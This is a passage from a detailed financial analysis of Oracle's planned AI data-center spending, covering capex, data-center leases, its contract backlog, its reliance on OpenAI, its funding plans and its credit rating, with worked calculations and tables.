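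Oracle's reported capex would be $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, up 62% to 71% from the year before. Subtracting prepayments of $20 billion at the low end or $25 billion at the high end leaves net cash capex of $70 billion, up about 47%. Prepayments therefore explain only part of the rise in spending.

Oracle did not forecast free cash flow for fiscal 2027 in June, but a hypothetical example shows how the plan could affect it. Suppose Oracle's operations produce $35 billion before prepayments, up from $27.4 billion, and customers prepay $20 billion. If reported capex is $90 billion, free cash flow is $35 billion plus $20 billion minus $90 billion, or -$35 billion. If customers prepay only $15 billion and the other $5 billion comes from manufacturers, free cash flow falls to -$40 billion, although net cash capex is still $70 billion. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion in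 debt and equity that year.

### Capex since June

In the quarter to August, Oracle's reported capex was $28 billion and its net cash capex was $18 billion. Operating cash flow was $23 billion, a quarterly record that Maxson attributed partly to customer prepayments. Subtracting reported capex gives free cash flow of minus $5 billion, while subtracting net cash capex would give a $5 billion surplus. If the whole $10 billion difference between the two capex figures was prepayments, operating cash flow would have been about $13 billion without them.

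Maxson kept the full-year plan at $90 billion to $95 billion but changed the net figure from "around" $70 billion to "not more than" $70 billion. Oracle had already spent about 30% of the reported total in one quarter. To stay within the plan, it can spend an average of only $21 billion to $22 billion in each of the other three. Maxson said capex would be uneven through the year.

The unchanged plan is only modest evidence that Oracle will keep to it, since Oracle also left its forecast unchanged in March 2026, just before the overshoot. The contracts Oracle added in the quarter to August look less likely to cause another overshoot, because Maxson said they would not affect capex until fiscal 2028 or later.

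At its investor day on October 28, Oracle said capex would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and decline in fiscal 2029, according to Eastmoney's *甲骨文指引2028财年下半年自由现金流转正 股价涨超10%* (2026). Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026) reported that Maxson expected positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028, and more than $30 billion of it in fiscal 2029. Analysts had expected negative free cash flow that year, according to Dina's *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (2026).

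This was more definite than Oracle's annual report, in which the company expected capex to keep rising in fiscal 2027 "and in the following fiscal years" (quoted by capefearadvisors in *Oracle, Adding It Up*). A two-year peak still implies that fiscal 2028 spending will be much closer to the fiscal 2027 level than to fiscal 2026's $55.7 billion.

Oracle could also decide to spend more. In September, Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked whether capex might climb higher after fiscal 2028, and neither Magouyrk nor Maxson ruled that out. Magouyrk answered that Oracle's business could grow without Oracle supplying all of the capital. Maxson said Oracle's projects would generate plenty of cash once they were running, and that the company still had to decide how much more to invest in growth.

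Oracle's capex could fall even if just as much equipment was going into its data centers, because customers could be buying more of it or suppliers could be financing more of it. In June, Maxson had said that the $20 billion to $25 billion did not involve vendor financing, in which a supplier lets the buyer pay later. By October, the company's statement listed vendor financing, along with prepayments and customer-supplied hardware, among the ways it would reduce its upfront cash needs. When a buyer pays a supplier over several years, accounting rules can class the payments as debt repayment rather than capex, so Oracle's capex could fall while it still owed money for new equipment.

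Oracle expects to report its next results on December 14, 2026, though Ken Bond, its head of investor relations, said in September that the date could change. If capital spending in the quarter to November was again $28 billion, Oracle will have spent about as much in the first half of fiscal 2027 as in all of fiscal 2026, leaving $34 billion to $39 billion of its plan for the second half.

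## What does the spending build, and for which customers?

Oracle's capital spending mainly buys chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centers that other companies build and own. By the end of May 2026, Oracle had also committed to pay $260 billion in rent, almost all of it for data centers, under leases that had not yet started. This rent is not part of its capital spending. Oracle's five largest sites are in the same four states as OpenAI's Stargate project, and OpenAI's contract could make up nearly half of Oracle's backlog.

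### What Oracle buys and what it rents

Training a large model means splitting one calculation among thousands of GPUs, which pass partial results to one another many times a second, so they have to be close together and share a very fast network. The building needs a very large power supply, and it needs powerful cooling because nearly all the electricity the GPUs use turns into heat.

| Part of the data center | What it does | How Oracle usually pays |
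| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs and the servers that hold them | Train and run AI models | Capex, unless the customer supplies the GPUs |
| Network equipment | Lets thousands of GPUs work on one task | Capex |
| Storage and ordinary servers | Hold data and run the rest of the cloud | Capex |
| Land and building | House and cool the equipment | Rent |
| Power supply | Brings in electricity or generates it on site | Rent, or a separate power contract |

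The leases evidently don't cover all of Oracle's data-center power, although Kehring had told analysts that they include power. Oracle's annual report lists $13.3 billion of purchase obligations, primarily for data-center power, with more than half due after fiscal 2031. Like the rent, these payments come mostly out of operating cash flow and don't count as capex.

Soon after the fiscal year ended, Oracle also committed to buying $19 billion of cloud infrastructure assets under a five-year agreement that starts in fiscal 2027. Oracle did not say what the assets were or who would supply them.

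Most of the building is in the United States. Oracle's long-lived assets there, which include leased data centers as well as equipment, rose from $45.4 billion to $102.7 billion in fiscal 2026. This rise made up 78% of the worldwide increase.

### $260 billion of leases that had not started

Suppose a developer agrees to build a data hall and rent it to a firm for 15 years at $10 a year. Signing commits the firm to paying $150. The lease does not yet appear on its balance sheet, because under US accounting rules a tenant records a lease only when the landlord makes the property available.

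When the hall opens, the firm records a liability equal to the present value of the 15 payments. The liability is about $99 at a discount rate of 5.7%, the average on Oracle's leases in May 2026. The firm then pays $10 a year out of its operating cash flow. Its capex is zero throughout, although it has committed to pay $150 over 15 years.

Finance leases, a smaller group, resemble purchases made with borrowed money. Most of each payment can count as debt repayment, which lowers neither operating cash flow nor free cash flow. At the end of May, Oracle owed $7.7 billion on finance leases and $30.2 billion on ordinary operating leases. The total of $37.9 billion was more than double the $16.4 billion of a year earlier.

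The $260 billion in leases comes on top of that. Oracle expected these leases to start between the summer of 2026 and fiscal 2029 and to last 15 to 19 years. If the rent is the same every year, it will be $14 billion to $17 billion a year once all the leases have started. In fiscal 2026, Oracle had lease costs of $3.4 billion and operating cash flow of $32.0 billion.

The $260 billion is a sum of future payments, so it is not directly comparable with Oracle's debt. If the payments were spread evenly over 17 years and discounted in the same way as those for the data hall above, their present value would be roughly $160 billion. On this rough estimate, the leases will eventually add more to Oracle's liabilities than its borrowings, which were $129.5 billion at the end of May.

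Oracle has also taken on part of one developer's risk by guaranteeing up to $3.3 billion of that landlord's borrowing, which was due to mature in September 2026.

One advantage of leasing is that if a developer finishes a building late, Oracle's rent will normally start late too. But if the building is ready before the chips or the power, Oracle may have to pay for space that earns nothing. Oracle warns of this in its annual report, and of possible penalties when equipment arrives late.

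The new leases also run for at least 15 years, while about 80% of Oracle's backlog of contracted revenue is due within five. Oracle acknowledges in its annual report that lease terms typically don't match customer contracts in length or price. It will therefore have to renew its customers' contracts or find new customers for the same buildings, probably more than once.

### The five largest sites

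On the June call, Magouyrk described Oracle's five largest sites. The table combines his remarks from Moomoo's transcript with details from 龙's Chinese transcript of the September call, in *甲骨文电话会*.

| Site | Contract date | First delivery to customer | Capacity, power and progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | – | Already under way | About 820 megawatts in eight buildings, 75% delivered by September |
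| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | First half of 2027 | Gigawatt scale; 115 megawatts of power available by June, over a month early |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | September 2025 | First half of 2027 | "Gigawatts" of on-site fuel cells |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | September 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Power from the local grid |
| Saline, Michigan | October 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Core of the network due by the end of 2026, ahead of schedule |

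The total for Abilene is calculated from figures given on the September call, where Magouyrk said six of the eight buildings were complete and their 618 megawatts were 75% of the site's capacity. He did not give totals for the other four sites in his June remarks.

The Next Web describes Abilene as part of Stargate, a project of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, with sites in Texas, Wisconsin, Michigan and New Mexico. It puts Stargate's planned capacity at nearly seven gigawatts and the projected investment at more than $400 billion. Those totals may include sites Oracle does not run. But Oracle's five largest sites are in the same four states, so OpenAI is probably the main customer at most or all of them.

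Oracle's backlog (RPO) rose by $317 billion in the quarter to August 2025, and the contracts for the four newer sites date from August to October. Oracle therefore seems to have secured the sites at about the time it sold their capacity, or soon afterwards. This supports its claim that it builds only for customers who have already committed. It also means that in 2025 Oracle sold a great deal of computing capacity in data centers that had not yet been built.

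The newer sites take from about a year and a half to a little over two years to go from contract to first delivery. Fiscal 2027 ends on May 31, 2027, so Saline and Port Washington can't bring in any revenue from customer deliveries that year, and Shackelford and Doña Ana can bring in only a little. Oracle will still have to buy equipment for at least some of these sites during the year, so part of the planned $90 billion to $95 billion in capex is for revenue that starts in fiscal 2028.

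### How much capacity Oracle has delivered

The industry measures AI data centers by their electrical capacity, because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, with more than 300,000 GPUs, or at least 350 per megawatt.

| Period | Forecast | Delivered |
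| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2026, all sites | – | More than 1.2 gigawatts |
| First quarter of fiscal 2027, all sites | "Approaching" 1 gigawatt | 850 megawatts |
| Abilene, share complete by early September | 77% | 75% |

Whether 850 megawatts missed the June forecast depends on how one reads "approaching", but Oracle did fall somewhat short of another forecast Magouyrk made that month. He said the quarter's deliveries would nearly equal those of the previous four quarters combined, and in September he put them at 73% of that total. Abilene was only two percentage points behind, or about 16 megawatts, so most of the shortfall must have come from other sites.

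The shortfall did not visibly hurt the quarter's revenue, which grew 30%, slightly more than the 27% to 29% Oracle had forecast. Deliveries late in a quarter add little to that quarter's revenue anyway. Oracle also worked much faster at Abilene, where it delivered 131,000 GPUs in the quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the previous one. Magouyrk said the customer now needed only 24 hours to test and accept new capacity there.

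Abilene accounted for between a third and a half of the quarter's deliveries, depending on whether one counts megawatts or GPUs. The rest went to sites that Oracle did not single out. Oracle expected to finish Abilene in the quarter ending in November. After that, Oracle's growth will depend on other sites until Shackelford and Doña Ana open.

From June 2025 to August 2026, Oracle reported $83.7 billion of capex and delivered a little over two gigawatts, or about $41 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the $90 billion to $95 billion planned for fiscal 2027 would pay for roughly 2.2 to 2.3 gigawatts, nearly twice what Oracle delivered in fiscal 2026.

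The estimated cost of the AI capacity could be much too high or much too low. It may be too high because some of the capex went on databases and ordinary computing, and some on equipment that customers had not yet received. But customers may have bought some of the GPUs in the delivered capacity themselves, which would make the estimate too low.

### Permits in New Mexico and power in Wisconsin

Analysts asked in September whether the sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin might be late. The two sites face different obstacles because they get their electricity in different ways.

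Oracle plans to generate power at Doña Ana with fuel cells from Bloom Energy. A fuel cell produces electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. It emits far less smog-forming pollution than a gas turbine, but it still emits carbon dioxide. Generating power on site avoids the wait for a large grid connection, but the site needs an air permit. Magouyrk said construction was going well, the permit application was in progress, and the fuel cells would have very low emissions and use very little water.

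Port Washington needs electricity from the grid. Magouyrk said construction there was also going very well and that Oracle was working with the local power regulator on the supply.

According to 龙, he then said that neither site had contributed to the 850 megawatts and that neither would affect Oracle's revenue or earnings guidance for fiscal 2027. He added that Oracle has data centers across the United States and abroad, and that large sites open in stages, so a delay at one would not cause a sudden shortfall in a quarter's results.

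The assurance about fiscal 2027 is believable, but a delay would mostly affect fiscal 2028 and later, when Oracle expects much more revenue from its backlog. Port Washington was never due to deliver anything before July 2027, which is in fiscal 2028. Doña Ana could have delivered a little in the last months of fiscal 2027, but Oracle's guidance apparently doesn't depend on that.

Good progress on construction is only partly reassuring, because a finished building might still have no electricity. Oracle wrote in its annual report that it had already had difficulty securing reliable and affordable power. It also listed permits, grid connections and government limits on data-center construction as possible causes of delay.

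Magouyrk's point about spreading the risk is stronger for Oracle as a whole than for its largest contracts. Oracle has many data centers but only a few gigawatt-scale sites, and four of the five largest had not yet opened. If one of these opens a year late, Oracle can't easily move a customer that needs hundreds of thousands of connected GPUs into spare space elsewhere.

### When the backlog becomes revenue

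Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO) were $638 billion at the end of May, more than nine times its revenue for fiscal 2026. Oracle estimated in its annual report when it would recognize this amount as revenue.

| Period after May 31, 2026 | Share of RPO | Amount | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 12 months | 12% | $77 billion | $77 billion |
| Months 13 to 36 | 34% | $217 billion | $108 billion |
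| Months 37 to 60 | 34% | $217 billion | $108 billion |
| Later | 20% | $128 billion | – |

The first 12 months are fiscal 2027, for which Oracle forecast revenue of $90 billion, so it had contracted about 85% of that revenue before the year began. The rest has to come from new software licenses, hardware, renewals and other sales. Oracle's main risk for the year is opening its data centers late, rather than failing to find customers.

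At the end of fiscal 2025, about a third of Oracle's $138 billion backlog, or roughly $46 billion, was due within 12 months. The amount due within 12 months rose by about two-thirds in fiscal 2026, while the total backlog rose by 363%. Most of the backlog Oracle added is due in fiscal 2028 or later.

Contracts cover much less of Oracle's longer-term target. At its October investor day, Oracle (2026) forecast revenue of at least $225 billion for fiscal 2030. The backlog in May contained about $108 billion a year for fiscal 2030 and 2031, just under half the target. Oracle can expect much of the rest from customers who renew each year, such as those who pay for software support, but it still needs many new AI contracts and the data centers to serve them.

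By the end of August, RPO had grown by another $26 billion to $664 billion. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the quarter. Maxson said these would bring in no revenue until fiscal 2028 or later, and that Oracle now expected to recognize about half of total RPO within 36 months.

Half of $664 billion is $332 billion, up $39 billion from $293 billion for the 36-month window in May. Maxson had predicted in June that the near-term percentages would rise, but part of what looks like a marked acceleration is automatic. The window moved forward three months, taking in about $27 billion of revenue that had previously been too far off, while a smaller amount dropped out because Oracle had recognized it. "About half" is also rounded. If the true share was 48%, the increase would be $26 billion, and most of it could have come from the passage of time and the new contracts.

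### How much of the backlog is OpenAI's?

Oracle has named OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, AMD and xAI among its cloud customers, but it does not publish each one's share of the backlog. The best figure for OpenAI comes from OpenAI's own September 2025 announcement, *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center sites*, which valued the partnership with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years.

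The next table assumes that the whole $300 billion is in Oracle's RPO and that the amount has not changed.

| Date | Total RPO | OpenAI's share at $300 billion | All other customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 31, 2025 | $455 billion | 66% | $155 billion |
| May 31, 2026 | $638 billion | 47% | $338 billion |
| August 31, 2026 | $664 billion | 45% | $364 billion |

On this assumption, the backlog from other customers more than doubled in a year and OpenAI's share fell from two-thirds to less than half. The share could be higher than the table shows if OpenAI has signed more contracts since. Bowman wrote, without giving a source, that the recent increase in RPO "is thought to include OpenAI". The share could be lower if part of the partnership was not firm enough to count as RPO, or if Oracle has already recognized some of the revenue.

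Paying $300 billion evenly over five years would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year, more than its entire revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled. In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

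OpenAI's payments should rise to $60 billion a year as the sites open, and most of the capacity is due in 2027 or later. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, and another year or two of fast growth would make the payments much easier to afford. But OpenAI also has to pay for staff, research and other suppliers. If it could spend 40% of its revenue on Oracle's services, it would need revenue of $150 billion a year, three times the November figure. Until then, Oracle's largest contract depends partly on investors' willingness to keep funding OpenAI's losses.

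Oracle warns in general terms in its annual report that some customers may be heavily indebted, and that parts of its cloud infrastructure business depend on a few large customers. If one of them could not pay, Oracle might have to keep paying for data centers it did not need. Prepaid contracts reduce this risk, but most of the backlog dates from before Oracle began signing them in large numbers.

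### Is the customer base widening?

Magouyrk said in June that AI would have many winners and that Oracle wanted all of them as customers. His main evidence was that four customers had signed contracts for "more than $8 billion" in the quarter to May. It is unclear from Moomoo's transcript whether that figure applies to each customer or to all four combined.

Magouyrk probably meant that each of the four contracts was worth more than $8 billion. Oracle signed $67 billion of AI contracts that quarter, so a combined $8 billion from four customers would have been poor evidence of diversification. Four contracts of more than $8 billion each would total more than $32 billion, or about half of the quarter's AI contracts. Magouyrk did not name the customers, so OpenAI could be one of them, but at least three others would still have made very large commitments. Together with the contracts that Meta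 and Nvidia signed in 2025, this is fairly good evidence that Oracle no longer relies on OpenAI alone for its largest deals.

Oracle also has many small AI customers, but they could not replace a large one. In the quarter to May, 59 customers had contracts up for renewal, covering 30,500 GPUs in total, or about 520 each. In the following quarter, Oracle installed 131,000 GPUs at Abilene alone, enough for about 250 customers of that size. Magouyrk says Oracle can move capacity from one customer to another, and in a shortage it probably could. But the new customer for a site as large as Abilene would almost certainly have to be another leading AI developer or one of the largest technology companies.

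## Where will the money come from?

Oracle expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027 by borrowing and selling shares. Half of that would come from a share sale it had announced in February. Equipment and dividends would cost about $76 billion that year, net of customers' prepayments, so Oracle's operations had to supply roughly $36 billion, nearly a third more than the year before. In October, Oracle promised to raise at most another $20 billion through fiscal 2030.

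### What was new in June

On February 1, Oracle (2026) published a plan to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during calendar 2026, about half from debt and half from equity. The debt was to come from a single bond sale early in the year, with no further bonds until 2027. A small part of the equity was to come from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and turns into ordinary shares on a set date. The rest was to come from an at-the-market issuance of up to $20 billion, in which a bank gradually sells new shares on the stock exchange at the going price.

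In March, Oracle said it had raised $30 billion from bonds and preferred stock within days of the announcement and had received far more orders than it could fill. Bisnow's *Oracle Aims To Calm Investor Fears With $50B AI Funding Plan* reported a bond sale of up to $25 billion. Oracle had not yet started the at-the-market issuance, so investors knew in March that $20 billion of new shares was still to come.

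The June figures are hard to compare with this plan because they cover fiscal years. Oracle said it had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026, and would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027.

| Money raised or planned | Amount | In the February plan? | Fiscal year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other borrowing | About $18 billion | No | 2026 |
| Bonds sold in February | About $25 billion | Yes | 2026 |
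| Preferred stock | $5 billion | Yes | 2026 |
| At-the-market issuance | $20 billion | Yes | 2027 |
| Further debt and equity | About $20 billion | No | 2027 |

Only the last row was new in June. Adding June's $40 billion to February's $50 billion counts the share sale twice. Russ Mould, investment director at the broker AJ Bell, may have made a similar mistake in Reuters' *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (2026), where he said investors seemed to be balking at plans to raise "a further $40 billion".

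The other $20 billion was still a fairly large surprise. CreditSights' *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts* (2026) had predicted net borrowing of $10 billion in each of fiscal 2027 and 2028. Oracle did not say in June how it would divide the new $20 billion between debt and shares. It said it expected to issue no more debt of any kind in calendar 2026, so any borrowing would have to come in the last five months of the fiscal year, from January to May 2027.

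### Sources and uses of cash in fiscal 2027

Oracle had not spent all of the $48 billion it raised in fiscal 2026. Its cash rose by $20.5 billion that year, equal to more than 40% of the amount raised, so it started fiscal 2027 with $31.3 billion in cash.

The table sets out what Oracle had to pay for in fiscal 2027 and compares it with a similar calculation in Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?*

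| Fiscal 2027, $ billion | Based on net cash capex | Morningstar's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capex | 70 | 90–95 |
| Common dividends | 6 | Left out |
| Total to pay for | 76 | 90–95 |
| Customer prepayments and timing effects | Already deducted | 20–25 |
| New debt and equity | 40 | 40 |
| Left for operations to supply | 36 | 30 |

The first column assumes Oracle keeps its dividend at 50 cents a quarter on about 3 billion shares, replaces its maturing debt with new debt, and ends the year with as much cash as it started with. The column leaves out about $0.3 billion of preferred dividends. Since the $70 billion is already net of prepayments, the $36 billion has to come from operating cash flow before prepayments.

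Operating cash flow was $27.4 billion in fiscal 2026, so it would have to grow 31% for the plan to balance. Oracle forecast that revenue would grow 34%. If cash flow grew at the same rate, it would reach just under $37 billion, which would be enough.

The plan could also go wrong in several ways without leaving Oracle short of cash in fiscal 2027. If operations produced no more cash than in fiscal 2026, the gap would be about $9 billion. If customers also paid $10 billion later than expected, the gap would be about $19 billion, and Oracle would end the year with about $12 billion of cash, more than the $10.8 billion it had in May 2025.

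Morningstar was more worried, writing that the remaining $30 billion would use up most of Oracle's operating cash flow, "pushing its balance sheet to its limit". Its calculation leaves out the dividend, which makes Oracle's position look stronger than it is, but also ignores the cash Oracle already had, which makes it look weaker.

Morningstar's concern makes more sense for the years after fiscal 2027. In June it expected Oracle's capex to pass $100 billion by fiscal 2028 and reach $150 billion by fiscal 2030. Its model included more than $250 billion of debt, equity, leases and other funding between fiscal 2026 and 2031. Even so, it didn't expect Oracle to have serious trouble refinancing its debt, because Oracle had committed to keeping an investment-grade credit rating.

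### What it costs to sell $20 billion of shares

Oracle had about 2.9 billion shares before the at-the-market issuance. The number of new shares it has to sell depends on the share price, which was about $200 just before the June results and a little above $140 after the October investor day. The last column of the table assumes a yearly profit of $23.2 billion, which is $8.00 a share before the sale.

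| Sale price | New shares | Increase in share count | Existing holders' stake afterwards | Earnings per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 100 million | 3.4% | 96.7% | $7.73 |
| $140 | 143 million | 4.9% | 95.3% | $7.62 |

The sale would reduce earnings per share by 27 cents at the higher price and 38 cents at the lower one. Oracle gave its guidance of $8.05 a share in the same release as the funding plan, so it had presumably allowed for the new shares, and the dilution is not a reason to lower that figure.

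Borrowing the money would have cost about as much at first. At an assumed interest rate of 6% and a tax rate of 20%, a $20 billion loan would cost $0.96 billion a year after tax, or 33 cents a share.

The difference appears later, because interest stays the same while new shareholders share in any growth in profit. At its October investor day, Oracle set a target of at least $21 in earnings per share for fiscal 2030. If profit reached $21 for each of the original 2.9 billion shares, the new shares would reduce that figure by 70 to 99 cents, while the loan would still reduce it by 33 cents. If the data centers earned less than expected, the shares would be the cheaper choice, since Oracle never has to repay them. Oracle gave up part of the gain if the data centers succeed to reduce the danger if they fail, which suits a company already so deeply in debt.

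### Debt, interest and the credit rating

Oracle's borrowings grew from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and $7.2 billion of the total was due within a year. Interest cost $4.6 billion over the year and reached an annual rate of $5.8 billion in the final quarter, about 4.4% of the debt. Operating profit in that quarter was 4.3 times the interest bill, down from 5.2 times a year earlier.

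Lenders usually compare debt with EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure, May 2026 | Debt as a multiple of EBITDA |
| --- | --- |
| All borrowings, EBITDA from the GAAP accounts | 4.3 |
| All borrowings, EBITDA before stock compensation and restructuring | 3.5 |
| Borrowings minus cash, EBITDA before stock compensation and restructuring | 2.7 |

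An analysis carried by Euronext also gives the 4.3 figure. None of these measures includes leases. CreditSights, which counts them, had estimated 4.2 times for the end of fiscal 2026 and about 3.8 a year later, a forecast it made before Oracle announced its capex plan.

S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook in 2025 and warned that it could lower the rating if debt, by S&P's measure, stayed above 3.5 times EBITDA. On July 9, 2026, it cut the rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, with a stable outlook, according to PPC Land. The next rating down is speculative grade, or "junk". S&P also cut Oracle's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3, which makes it harder for the company to borrow for a few weeks or months at a time.

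S&P's reasons were largely the June announcements. It raised its forecast for Oracle's fiscal 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. PPC Land put the resulting cash deficit at $42 billion. That figure is probably a forecast for fiscal 2027, because Oracle's free cash flow in fiscal 2026 was minus $23.7 billion.

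S&P was also concerned about Oracle's changing mix of revenue. It expected cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% in fiscal 2028. Lenders used to rely on thousands of companies renewing their software support, but now depend much more on a few AI developers, above all OpenAI, which S&P called a "key credit risk".

When S&P downgraded Oracle, bond investors were already demanding yields on its ten-year bonds that were closer to junk than to investment grade, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

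Higher rates would hurt Oracle only slowly, because they apply to new debt. If it replaced the $7.2 billion due within a year at a rate two percentage points higher, its interest bill would rise by $144 million a year, or less than 3%. The bigger effect of losing its investment-grade rating would be on how much Oracle could borrow, since many bond funds can't buy junk bonds or can hold only a small amount. With a junk rating, Oracle would find it much harder to repeat its February bond sale, which raised about $25 billion in a few days.

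### Does Oracle depend on markets more than its rivals do?

Mould mainly argued that Oracle is "more at the mercy of markets" because, unlike the largest cloud companies, it began this round of spending without much cash or cash flow. The cash-flow statements in the companies' annual reports support this. The table covers the last financial year each company had completed by mid-2025, when Oracle's spending began to rise sharply, plus Oracle's fiscal 2026.

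| Company | Year ending | Operating cash flow | Capex | Cash flow per $1 of capex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $136 billion | $65 billion | $2.11 |
| Alphabet | December 2024 | $125 billion | $53 billion | $2.39 |
| Amazon | December 2024 | $116 billion | $83 billion | $1.40 |
| Meta | December 2024 | $91 billion | $37 billion | $2.45 |
| Oracle | May 2025 | $21 billion | $21 billion | $0.98 |
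| Oracle | May 2026 | $32 billion | $56 billion | $0.57 |

The four larger companies could have raised their capex by at least 40% without needing any outside money. Oracle could not have raised its capex at all without it, and a year later cash from its operations covered little more than half of its capex. The larger companies have also increased their spending greatly since then, so they probably have less spare cash flow now. But Oracle plans capex on a similar scale to theirs, and its business generates only a fraction of their cash.

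S&P also sees Oracle's smaller computing needs as a weakness, The Decoder reports. If a customer failed, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of the capacity it left behind for their own work, but Oracle has much less use for it. A default by OpenAI, for example, would therefore damage Oracle's cash flow more than theirs, and would come when Oracle most needed lenders.

Oracle is also trying to raise money at the same time as many other companies. Reuters cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related debt issuance worldwide would more than double in 2026, to nearly $570 billion. If lenders become scarce, Oracle, whose credit rating is one notch above junk, is likely to have trouble borrowing before Microsoft does.

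Analysts at J.P. Morgan accepted the borrowing as a necessary trade-off for faster long-term growth, though they listed the rising debt among the risks. Another analyst told Reuters that demand was real but that the funding question was "getting harder, not easier". These views are compatible, because Oracle can have excellent reasons to spend and still need outside funding to do it.

### The $20 billion limit

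Oracle (2026) reported in its September results that it had finished the at-the-market issuance by the end of August, raising the full $20 billion before commissions. That completed the February plan as announced. Oracle also said that its newest AI contracts did not change its plans to raise capital. *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that its borrowings had fallen to $125.3 billion and its cash had risen to $36.4 billion. Debt minus cash was about $89 billion, down from $98 billion in May. The share sales more than account for this drop, since free cash flow was still negative.

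On October 28, Oracle said it would raise at most another $20 billion through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt. This was the same $20 billion it had added to its plans in June. Maxson called it "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle".

Oracle had therefore settled the question it left open in June. It would raise about $30 billion of the $40 billion for fiscal 2027 by selling shares and borrow the rest. The $10 billion of new debt matches CreditSights' April forecast for that year, and Oracle now planned none of the $10 billion that CreditSights had expected it to borrow in fiscal 2028. This benefited lenders, but shareholders faced more dilution, because another $10 billion of shares at $140 would increase the share count by 71 million, or about 2.3%.

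The limit covers debt and equity, but not refinancing or data-center leases. Oracle is also counting on vendor financing, customer-supplied hardware and prepayments. Ehsan considers these arrangements the weakest part of the plan because they pass obligations to Oracle's partners and make Oracle more dependent on a few large AI customers.

These other sources may have to supply a lot of money. Maxson said Oracle would add seven gigawatts of data-center capacity in the next few years and have more than 10 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2028, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). Morningstar estimated that the capex planned for fiscal 2027 would bring nearly three gigawatts into service, which works out to a little over $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, seven gigawatts would cost more than $210 billion.

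If Oracle spends as much in fiscal 2028 as in fiscal 2027, its capex from September 2026 to May 2028 will be about $155 billion. Customers and suppliers would have to provide most of the remaining $55 billion or more. The gap could be smaller, because Oracle had already paid for some of the equipment and may not fill all of the new space by then.

### Can Oracle keep to the limit?

Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which starts in December 2027. Until then, it has to fund its spending from operating cash flow, the cash it already holds and the last $20 billion.

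If operations supply the full $36 billion in fiscal 2027, as in the sources-and-uses table, Oracle will end the year with about $31 billion of cash. If it then keeps $11 billion in reserve, as in May 2025, and pays about $3 billion of dividends over the next six months, it will have about $17 billion left for equipment spending beyond what operations bring in. That would cover about six months of shortfall at the fiscal 2027 rate, since $70 billion of spending that year would exceed cash from operations by $34 billion.

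So the planned funding is enough if the shortfall stops growing by the summer of 2027. That is plausible, because revenue should be rising quickly while capex stays near its peak. But the new gigawatt-scale sites are due to open in 2027, and a long delay at one of them would postpone revenue when Oracle has the least cash to spare. Oracle would then have to slow its spending, rely more on suppliers and customers for funding, or exceed the limit it set on raising money. That limit is a public commitment, and nothing Oracle has announced would legally stop it from raising more.

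Oracle is targeting at least $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. After dividends of a little over $6 billion, that would leave more than $23 billion to repay debt or build more data centers. Maxson said Oracle would fund its own growth from that year on. Morningstar's June forecast was very different, with capex still rising in fiscal 2030.

Maxson also promised that debt minus cash would be less than 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in fiscal 2029. On the simplest calculation, the ratio was already 2.7 in May 2026, so either the target allows it to rise or Oracle uses a stricter definition, perhaps one that counts leases. If Oracle does count leases, the target is demanding, because most of the $260 billion of rent it had signed for by May will be on its balance sheet by fiscal 2029.

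## Can the data centers earn enough to justify their cost?

Oracle expects gross margins of 30% to 40% on AI infrastructure, and a return on invested capital (ROIC) in the high 20s on large projects once they are fully running. Oracle's ROIC figure includes money that only recovers the cost of the equipment. A $100 investment that brings in $27 a year earns about 16% a year if the equipment lasts six years, but about 3% if it lasts four. Oracle's older GPUs are still in use and rent for more than they used to, but there is a severe shortage of computing power.

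### Oracle's example of a large project

The most detailed public figures come from Magouyrk's *Financial Analyst Meeting* (2025), which describes a contract that brings in $10 billion a year for six years. The data center in the example has a capacity of one gigawatt, according to CRN's *How Oracle Is Differentiating For The Agentic AI Era*. Oracle gave the total cost and said that equipment made up 65% of it. The rest of the table can be calculated from those two figures.

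| Example project | Per year | Over six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $60 billion |
| Computing, network and storage equipment | $4.2 billion | $25 billion |
| Land, buildings and power | $2.2 billion | $14 billion |
| Gross profit | $3.6 billion | $21 billion |

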